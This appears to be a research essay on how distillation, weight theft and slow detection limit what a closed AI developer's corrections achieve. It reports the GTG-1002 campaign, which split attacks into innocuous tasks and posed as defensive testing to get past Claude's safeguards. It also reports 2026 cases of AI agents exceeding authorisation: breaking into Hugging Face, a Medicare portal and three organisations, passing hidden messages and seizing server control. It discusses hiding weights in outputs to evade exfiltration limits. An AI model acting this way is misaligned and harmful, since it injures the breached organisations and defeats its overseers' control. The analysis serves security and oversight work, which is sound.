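Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges came to 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably.

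OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that about 16,000 requests came from more than 4,000 users during a surge in late July. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Google and xAI have also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to Congress in April.

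These companies compete with the ones they accuse, and nobody independent has checked their counts. Anthropic identified the companies it accused from evidence such as internet addresses and, in Moonshot's case, request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence can show that a company collected answers, but not what it did with them. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs, but their doing so does not show how much the training helped.

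The best-documented cases come from Chinese researchers' own publications. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes one case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. That is tiny compared with the alleged campaigns, so it is weak evidence of how companies trained their flagship models.

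Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Anthropic accused Z.ai in October of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters about the accusation. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. An analysis from Fudan University attributes the dispute to American unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

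The claim that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from American models remains unproven. Anthropic's October accusation concerns the later GLM-5.3, and its February post does not mention Z.ai. Claude Fable 5 is an especially unlikely source, because Anthropic launched it about a week before GLM-5.2. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3, though he thinks it could help future models.

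### Withdrawal comes too late for saved answers

A developer can stop a distiller from collecting more answers by banning its accounts or withdrawing the model, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already saved. It can continue training on them for years and reuse them for its next model.

A distiller can also collect a great deal before the developer acts. Anthropic dates the Alibaba campaign from 22 April to 5 June, so it averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, a company could collect 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models, in about 30 hours. Many exchanges would be too poor to train on. Good prompts take time to prepare, but a distiller can write them in advance and send them to each new model on the day it comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to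 that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI took about five days to notice and fix the sycophantic GPT-4o. If a developer withdrew a dangerous model that quickly, a distiller working at Alibaba's alleged pace could already have collected about 3.2 million exchanges with it.

The withdrawal would still prevent direct misuse until the parity date. Distillers need time to turn answers into a model, and Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for a training run. A correction in month 2.5, as in the formula given earlier, might therefore arrive while the student is still in training. It would prevent the same harm as before, but it would not lengthen the lag much. At most, it would stop the distiller from asking the teacher for more examples of whatever the student still does badly.

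Safeguards in place at launch limit distillation more than those added later. If a filter blocks requests for attack code from the first day, distillers can't save any to train on. But Anthropic's February post mostly describes requests for coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic sells those skills to ordinary customers, so it can't block all such requests, and a student model that learns them is also better prepared to learn hacking. The student model's developer then decides which safeguards to add.

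Once a model distilled from a closed one is published, other developers can distil from it in turn. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from than closed ones because researchers can modify and experiment with them. A developer that wants the same skills a year later may not need the closed model.

### How much of the lag distillation explains

In mid-2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he had seen no good analysis of how distillation affects the lag. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese developers' post-training and thinks its effect would be hard to express in months.

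The most useful estimate is Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power "several times" but does not close it. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Some of the evidence for Epoch AI's guess comes from Olmo 3, a fully open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in data.

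Suppose distillation cuts the cost of matching a closed model to a third, and that this cost falls fourfold each year anyway, as in the figures given earlier. Without distillation, a developer with a fixed budget would have to wait roughly 9.5 months (12 × ln 3 / ln 4) longer to afford the same model. If it doubled its budget every year, it would wait roughly 6.3 months longer.

Those waits are probably overestimates, because distillation reduces only some costs. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, and they still have to do the reinforcement learning themselves. If distillation cuts half of the costs to a third of their original level and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls by only a third and the waits are much shorter.

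| Distillation saves two thirds of | Wait with a fixed budget | Wait if the budget doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cost | 9.5 months | 6.3 months |
| Half the cost | 3.5 months | 2.3 months |

*How much longer a developer would take without distillation. The savings are illustrative.*

In the earlier example, adding 2.3 months to the four-month lag raises the harm prevented in a year from 3.1 months' worth to 4.9, and adding 6.3 months raises it to 8.1. Stopping distillation could therefore be worth a lot to a closed developer even if it explains only a modest part of Chinese progress.

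But developers who could no longer distil would look for training data elsewhere. Beren points out that China has plenty of experts who could write it, and suspects that Chinese laboratories use American models mainly because experts are slower and far more expensive. By hiring experts, developers could avoid some of the delay, but they would spend more.

Distillation also seems to matter less than it did. As developers do more reinforcement learning, a smaller share of a model's ability comes from copied answers. Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teacher models, and that a smaller teacher often works better.

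dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that Qwen 3.6 Plus regularly outperforms Claude Opus 4.6, the model Alibaba allegedly distilled it from, in security tests. Copying therefore can't fully explain Qwen's performance, though it could still have been a necessary start, since a distilled model can overtake its teacher with further training. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

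Distillation may matter more for a newly dangerous capability than it does on average. Lambert thinks copied answers help most when a model moves into an area where American models are far ahead, and Epoch AI expects much larger savings for narrow skills than for broad ability. A closed developer is most likely to want to withdraw a model over a skill that is both new and narrow.

Trends in test scores cannot show how much distillation affects the lag. SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's general index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. Chinese engineering, chip supplies and distillation could all have contributed to these changes, and SCSP acknowledges that the scores do not separate their effects.

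A better comparison would use closed models that outsiders could never query. Distillation would explain little of the lag if open models took about as long to match those as to match public ones, and more if they took much longer. Closed developers would have to publish the dates and test scores of models they had kept private, and withhold any similar model that a distiller could learn from. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still nearly matched it at attacks on V8. This is an imperfect test, though, because Z.ai could have learned from other Claude models that were on public sale.

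Developers could also measure directly how much computing power distillation saves. They could train the same base model twice with the same amount of reinforcement learning, starting once from a closed model's answers and once from human-written data. The experiment would not measure how quickly a developer could replace the closed model's answers.

### Attempts to stop it

Closed developers check customers' identities more carefully and hide their models' reasoning. They also look for thousands of similar requests from linked accounts, since a distiller's individual requests may look normal, and they share what they find. These measures had not visibly lengthened the lag when Kapoor wrote about it, but Anthropic has since added stronger ones.

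With Fable 5, Anthropic began passing suspicious requests to a weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the announcement, which says that Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that a filter associates with distillation, and that the user is notified. This keeps the best answers from distillers, but Opus 4.8 is still a strong model, and Lambert's experience with teacher models suggests that a distiller might lose little by using it.

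Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard, which reduced the quality of its answers on the development of advanced AI without telling the user. A passage of Anthropic's safety documentation quoted by Simon Willison (2026) lists distillation separately, among the cases where users could see the safeguard, though WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) treats the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected that it could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and made it visible.

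On 12 October, Anthropic announced that newer safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extracted by 90 to 99 per cent (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, The Straits Times). Where the cut falls in that range matters, because Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude and that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1. A 90 per cent cut would leave a campaign of MiniMax's size with 10 billion tokens, which might still be enough, while a 99 per cent cut would leave it with 1 billion, less than the estimate for R1.

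The figures are Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that they cover only Anthropic's platform. Distillers may have moved to other companies' models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays an anonymously sourced report that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. If so, one company's safeguards protect its own model but may do little to lengthen the lag.

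Defences against distillation also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, which could still be up to 1,000 in every million. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September the company has charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive, and that several developers have had to change their software. Anthropic says it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic and does not know how long the defences will hold.

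The US government has mostly responded with warnings. In April 2026, the White House science office accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Its memo told federal departments to share intelligence with AI companies but, as The Next Web notes, imposed no sanctions. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and on 8 September US agencies accused six Chinese companies by name, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports.

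Sanctions might deter a company that could lose foreign customers or suppliers. But Lambert expects distillation to be much harder to stop than chip shipments, because a developer can evade a ban on an online service far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips. He thinks that to end distillation, a closed developer would have to offer its best models only inside its own products, and he doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to other businesses.

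## What weight theft would change

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. The developer can still retrain, restrict or withdraw the version it runs, but those changes don't affect the stolen copy.

The stolen copy also lacks the original service's filters, account bans and usage logs, and the thief can remove its refusal training by fine-tuning, as anyone can with an open-weight model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could then distribute the unrestricted model widely.

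### A private copy and a public leak

A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep the weights private, because publishing them would alert the developer and give the state's rivals the same model. While the weights stay private, the developer can still patch or withdraw the model for everyone except the thief. If someone publishes them, anyone able to run them has the model's capabilities that day, rather than months later when open models catch up.

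A state that steals model weights could later lose them in a breach of its own. The standard work on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

The thief also needs computing power, though far less than the developer needed for training. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Lambert guessed that running Mythos would take around 100 high-end chips. Most individuals could not get that many, but a state could, even one that is short of chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model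 and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. If each did a quarter of the work of the chips Lambert had in mind, 16,000 would still run about 40 copies of Mythos. A country with this kind of shortage could gain more from stealing a model than from trying to train one.

A leaked closed model would also be harder for ordinary criminals to use than an official open-weight release. They can rent access to an open model such as GLM-5.3 from a hosting company, but a reputable host would probably refuse to run stolen weights.

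### RAND's attack categories and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, usually through a software flaw
- stealing or guessing employees' passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
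- going round that system, for instance by finding a second, less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, among which RAND includes distillation
- reaching isolated networks, or eavesdropping on them
- getting into buildings and tampering with equipment
- attacking suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people

A developer has to defend against all of these, because strong protection against hackers does not stop a bribed employee. Some methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also found eight methods that criminals and insiders probably could not use but leading state-backed groups could.

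RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
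| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, decoys that expose intruders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

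The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and some of the work towards it could take years.

Nearly all of them favoured confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them. A thief who copies encrypted weights without the key cannot run the model. RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for commercial use.

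### The level developers have reached

Anthropic has published more about its security than most AI developers. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The previous standard covered opportunistic attempts to steal the weights, and Anthropic describes the new one as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers".

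That covers less than SL3, though it sounds similar. Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, according to the change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 includes insiders, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Anthropic does have measures against them. Its published plans for ASL-3 included ending permanent access to the weights, requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access, and planting fake weights as a trap.

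In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks, which RAND requires for SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolation soon. But Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says that the prototype mostly tested how much such security would slow staff down, and that the company had set physical security aside in favour of other work.

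Anthropic also recommends security measures for the whole industry, such as SL4 and protection against insiders, even the chief executive, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If only one developer adopts SL4, it works more slowly than its competitors, which is probably why none has rushed to do so.

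Outsiders have little evidence for judging these efforts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes security as uneven across developers and finds no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to their safety frameworks. Those frameworks mostly contain promises about security rather than results. OpenAI's, for instance, calls for halting development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its security meets a set standard. A later RAND report on protecting research ideas is cautiously positive about the lower levels, saying that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" such measures.

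This suggests that leading developers can probably keep out ordinary criminals but should not count on keeping out a determined state. They may not be able to keep criminals out for long, either. RAND scored attackers on what they could do in 2024, when mainly states had large numbers of unknown software flaws to exploit. Models such as Mythos and GLM-5.3 can now find and exploit such flaws, so stopping a criminal group with a good open-weight model may take stronger defences than RAND assumed. According to rud.is (2026), hacking ability was the biggest cause of changes in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, including in its appendix on weight security.

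### Known leaks, and the Mythos case

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023. Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, that July, so the leak made a model of this kind public about four months before Meta chose to.

The other is Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that an anonymous user posted online in January 2024. Press reports at the time described its performance as close to GPT-4's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

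Nobody had to break into the developer's own systems in either case. Each developer had given its weights to outsiders, one of whom apparently passed them on. A developer that shares its weights with nobody avoids this risk, though it still faces risks from its own staff and suppliers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. The closest incident in 2026 was unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel got in by guessing the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information hackers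 had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to help guess the address. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access on 23 April.

The group could send Mythos requests, but there is no report that it obtained the weights, and Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic could therefore still patch or withdraw the model, and it could shut the group out by closing the route it used. The case still reflects badly on restricted access, because limiting a model to trusted users depends on the security of the contractors who can reach it.

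The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because the public record would look the same if a state had stolen a model and kept it private. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

### How theft and the lag interact

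Someone who steals a closed model's weights no longer has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Once one does, anyone can have a similar capability without stealing it. A theft one month after release therefore gives the thief a three-month lead over users of open models if those models lag by four months, and an 11-month lead if they lag by 12.

How much the developer loses depends on whether the thief publishes the weights. The table applies the earlier formula to both cases, again assuming that a correction comes in month 2.5 and a fifth of misuse stops for good.

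| | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Months in which the thief has an advantage | 3 | 11 |
| Harm prevented if there is no theft | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Harm prevented if the thief keeps the copy private | 2.95 | 8.55 |
| Harm prevented if the thief publishes the weights | 1.9 | 1.9 |

*Harm in months' worth, out of twelve. The third row assumes that the thief causes a tenth of all the harm and would otherwise have switched to an open model at parity.*

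After a public leak, parity comes in month 1 whether the original lag was short or long. The leak reduces the harm the developer can prevent by 1.2 months' worth under the short lag and 7.6 months' worth under the long one. Private theft reduces it much less in this example, but only because the thief is assumed to cause a tenth of the harm. That assumption could be far too low if the thief were preparing an attack on a power grid.

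The longer a government makes the lag, the more a thief gains by stealing the weights. The lead of 12 to 24 months over China that Anthropic hopes for would give Chinese intelligence a stronger reason to target American laboratories, and chip controls would make it harder to train a rival model instead. Such a policy therefore needs better weight security, because a single theft could undo much of it.

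If the lag is short, a state might wait rather than steal a single model, because three months of extra capability may not justify a risky operation when a similar model will soon be free to download. Theft is worth more to an intruder who stays in a developer's network for years and can copy each new model as it appears. If the copying always happens a month after release, the intruder is never more than a month behind, while everyone who relies on open models stays four months behind. By the time open models catch up with one stolen model, the intruder has a newer one.

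A thief can also steal the weights before the model is released. If open models take four months after release to catch up, a thief who copied the weights three months before release would have a seven-month lead over them.

*AI Security Priorities* puts the possible loss higher, at "potentially years of technological advantage". If the thief only runs the model, that estimate is hard to reconcile with open models lagging by four to seven months. It is more plausible if the thief uses the weights for research. They could train the model further or use its outputs to train other models, including the full token probabilities that a closed service keeps from customers. This might speed up the thief's next models long after open models had matched the stolen one, but nobody has measured by how much.

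The lag also affects how much a developer needs to slow a thief's copying of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the machines holding the weights, which would work even if nobody noticed the theft. If Lambert's guess of 8 trillion parameters for Mythos is right, its weights would take up about 8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy them in 18 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. With a cap of 6 megabits per second, copying would take about four months, by which time an open model might have caught up. If open models took twelve months to catch up, the cap would need to be about 2 megabits per second.

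These figures make the defence look stronger than it is, since a thief could first shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely. The standard also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the system, but a popular chatbot sends out an enormous amount of text. A thief might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output for this, and aims to raise the time needed for a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Anthropic's new system for confirming that answers come from a particular set of weights may also help prevent theft, though it was built mainly as a defence against sabotage.

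A developer that does not know about a theft will overestimate what its corrections achieve. It might withdraw a dangerous model and tell defenders that they have until open models catch up to prepare, even though a hostile state is already using a copy. If the developer discovers the theft, it has good reason to warn defenders at once and keep the model available to them so they can repair software.

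## Harm done before the developer finds out

Undetected theft of weights is an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that a developer can correct only what it knows about, and a correction can't undo harm already done. If an intruder has used a closed model to copy a company's customer records, banning the intruder's account does not bring the records back. Code that exploits a software flaw, once posted online, keeps working at least until the owners of the software install a fix. A user who has learned a technique from the model still knows it after the model is withdrawn. Banks sometimes recover stolen money, but taking the model offline doesn't help them do it.

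Some of the harm may come after the correction. Stolen passwords can let an intruder back in months later, and a fraudster can use stolen records for years. The harm per month in the earlier formula therefore has to include later harm from that month's misuse.

### Capabilities, weak safeguards and acts

A developer may learn late that its model has a dangerous capability, because tests before release can miss it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident showed advanced models could find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. The company was testing hacking ability at the time, so it expected some skill, but it learned the extent of that skill from a break-in at another company.

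A developer may also know about a capability but learn late that a safeguard against it does not work. For example, a model that refuses to attack a company might help a user who claims to be testing the company's defences.

Finally, a developer may learn late that a customer has misused the model, or that the model has done something nobody authorised.

Control over a closed model loses the most value when the developer discovers a capability late, because defenders have less time to prepare and open models may already have caught up. Developers can usually fix a weak safeguard faster, but until they do, anyone who knows how to get around it can. When a developer is late to learn of an intrusion involving its model, the victims lose the most, because with earlier warning they could have changed their passwords and shut the intruder out.

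### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

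The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after it detected the campaign, Anthropic mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It made the case public on 13 November, about two months after detection.

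The bans ended the group's use of Claude through those accounts, and may have saved some targets it had not yet broken into. Anthropic also improved its filters for hacking requests, which should make the same disguise less effective for the next group.

But the intruders had already taken credentials and proprietary data. In one database theft that Anthropic describes, Claude created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and those teams no longer needed Claude to get in. Only the victims could remove the hidden accounts and change the stolen passwords, so Anthropic's warnings to them probably mattered as much as its bans.

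GTG-1002 also kept its software, which was mostly freely available hacking tools. The group had connected these tools to Claude through an open standard and could have connected another model the same way. It is unclear how well another model would have worked in 2025. Even Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

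The attacks were fast compared with the response. A database theft like the one above took Claude two to six hours and required 5 to 20 minutes of work from the human operator. An account that Anthropic found only on the tenth day would have had time for 40 to 120 such thefts, one after another, though the group carried out far fewer.

Those ten days also don't measure how long the group went undetected. Anthropic writes that the disguise worked long enough to let the group launch its campaign, but it gives no date for the first attack. The group may have been active for days or months before September.

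### How long discovery took in 2026

Several incidents from 2026 are better dated. All of them happened while developers were training or testing their own models, so no customers were involved.

| Incident | Unauthorised act | Developer found out | Disclosure | Days from first act to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations | April to July | Between 21 and 30 July | Public on 30 July | 82 to 120 |
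| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Government told 10 September, public on 24 September | About 58 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told 20 July, public on 21 July | 9 |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, apparently about something else, and the company made the connection to the break-in the next day.

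An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round the restrictions on the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands and copied internal files and credentials, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the dates of the breach and of the notice to the government, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it identified the activity in mid-August.

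Anthropic announced its three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), having started looking only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the three between April and July but does not give the day of the first. The range in the table therefore runs from the shortest possible delay (an act on 30 April, found on 21 July) to the longest possible (an act on 1 April, found on 30 July).

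Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and all three delays are shorter than that. The table below shows how much of that time each delay would use up.

| | Share of a four-month lag | Share of a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7% | 4% |
| Medicare portal | 48% | 27% |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 67–98% | 38–56% |

The comparison favours the developers, because it counts the lag from a model's release but these delays only from the first unauthorised act. Suppose misuse of a new model begins a month after release and the developer takes as long to notice as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. The developer would then find out late in the third month. If open models catch up after four months, that leaves little more than a month in which a correction can deny misusers the capability.

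The delays vary so much partly because some harm is easier to see. Millions of people were talking to GPT-4o, so OpenAI noticed within days that it had become sycophantic. The Medicare agent copied some files from an old statistics portal, which was harder to notice because nothing stopped working.

### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

Nine days looks like a quick discovery, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them or failed to act. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

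- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the team on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July.
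- On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages and began to reach the internet again.

OpenAI knew about some of the acts early, but it had not understood that its agents could coordinate well enough to find a new way out whenever staff closed the old one. The managers who handled incidents did not realise how important the messages were. OpenAI took 55 days from 26 May to understand the problem.

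By then Hugging Face's own staff had already stopped the intrusion, so a correction could not help the company. OpenAI halted the test on 20 July and all use of the main model involved on 25 July, which could protect only possible later victims. Reacting faster to the break-in would hardly have been enough, because the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. Stopping the tests in June would probably have prevented the incident. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signs.

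Developers can also take a long time to tell the victim. OpenAI knew about the Medicare portal incident for nearly four weeks before it wrote to the Australian government, and it sent the message to a general email address. During those weeks, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no reason to replace the credentials the agent had copied. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more facts first. OpenAI now notifies victims even when it has only partial information.

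OpenAI has also begun to monitor models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. If warnings that fast become normal, the delays of mid-2026 will prove to have been unusually long. But monitoring is easier in a developer's own tests, because the developer knows what the model is supposed to be doing. When a customer asks for a scan of a company's network, the developer often cannot tell whether the company agreed to it.

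### What records make possible

OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face intrusion because both companies had kept records. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

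If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private machines, Hugging Face could still have detected and stopped the attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. But no developer would have had the other half of the evidence, and nobody could have searched the attacker's history for further victims.

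A closed developer's records are most valuable for finding harm that nobody has noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Its announcement also led Anthropic to examine 141,006 test runs, a count from Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026). Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

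Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. OpenAI is spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, covering tests back to November 2025. A developer with good records can therefore discover an agent's act many months later. That is too late to stop it, but the victim can still repair the damage. This benefit doesn't depend on how far behind open models are.

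Records help only once somebody looks at them. Evidence of the Medicare breach existed from 18 June, but OpenAI found it only after a much larger incident prompted a search. Each developer also sees only its own service, so Anthropic knows what GTG-1002 did with Claude but cannot see whether the group was using other models at the same time.

The developer decides who else may investigate an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That scope excluded most of the earlier warnings and, according to a later Fortune article (2026), a separate incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

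Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can keep logs too, but a careful attacker has good reason to avoid them.

### Why the known delays may mislead

Researchers can measure how long an incident went undetected only once someone has discovered it. Suppose ten break-ins happen on 1 June, and the developer finds five after one month and the other five after eight. The average delay is 4.5 months, but anyone who calculates it in October knows about only the first five and gets one month.

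This problem is severe for the incidents of 2026 because they are so recent. An act from April that takes ten months to discover will not appear in any figures until February 2027. The longest delay in the table is about four months, and as of early October no recorded delay could be much longer than six months for anything that happened from April onwards.

Developers are also more likely to detect conspicuous misuse. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, at times several a second, and Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually led the company to discover it. A spy who made a few ordinary-looking requests a day might never have been noticed. Quiet misuse probably takes longer to find on average, so leaving out undetected cases makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

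There is some bias in the other direction, because the Medicare case and Anthropic's three cases came to light in one-off searches of old records, which tend to turn up old incidents. Developers that search continuously should find new incidents sooner, so the 2026 figures are a poor guide to later delays. The incidents that the one-off searches missed are still unknown.

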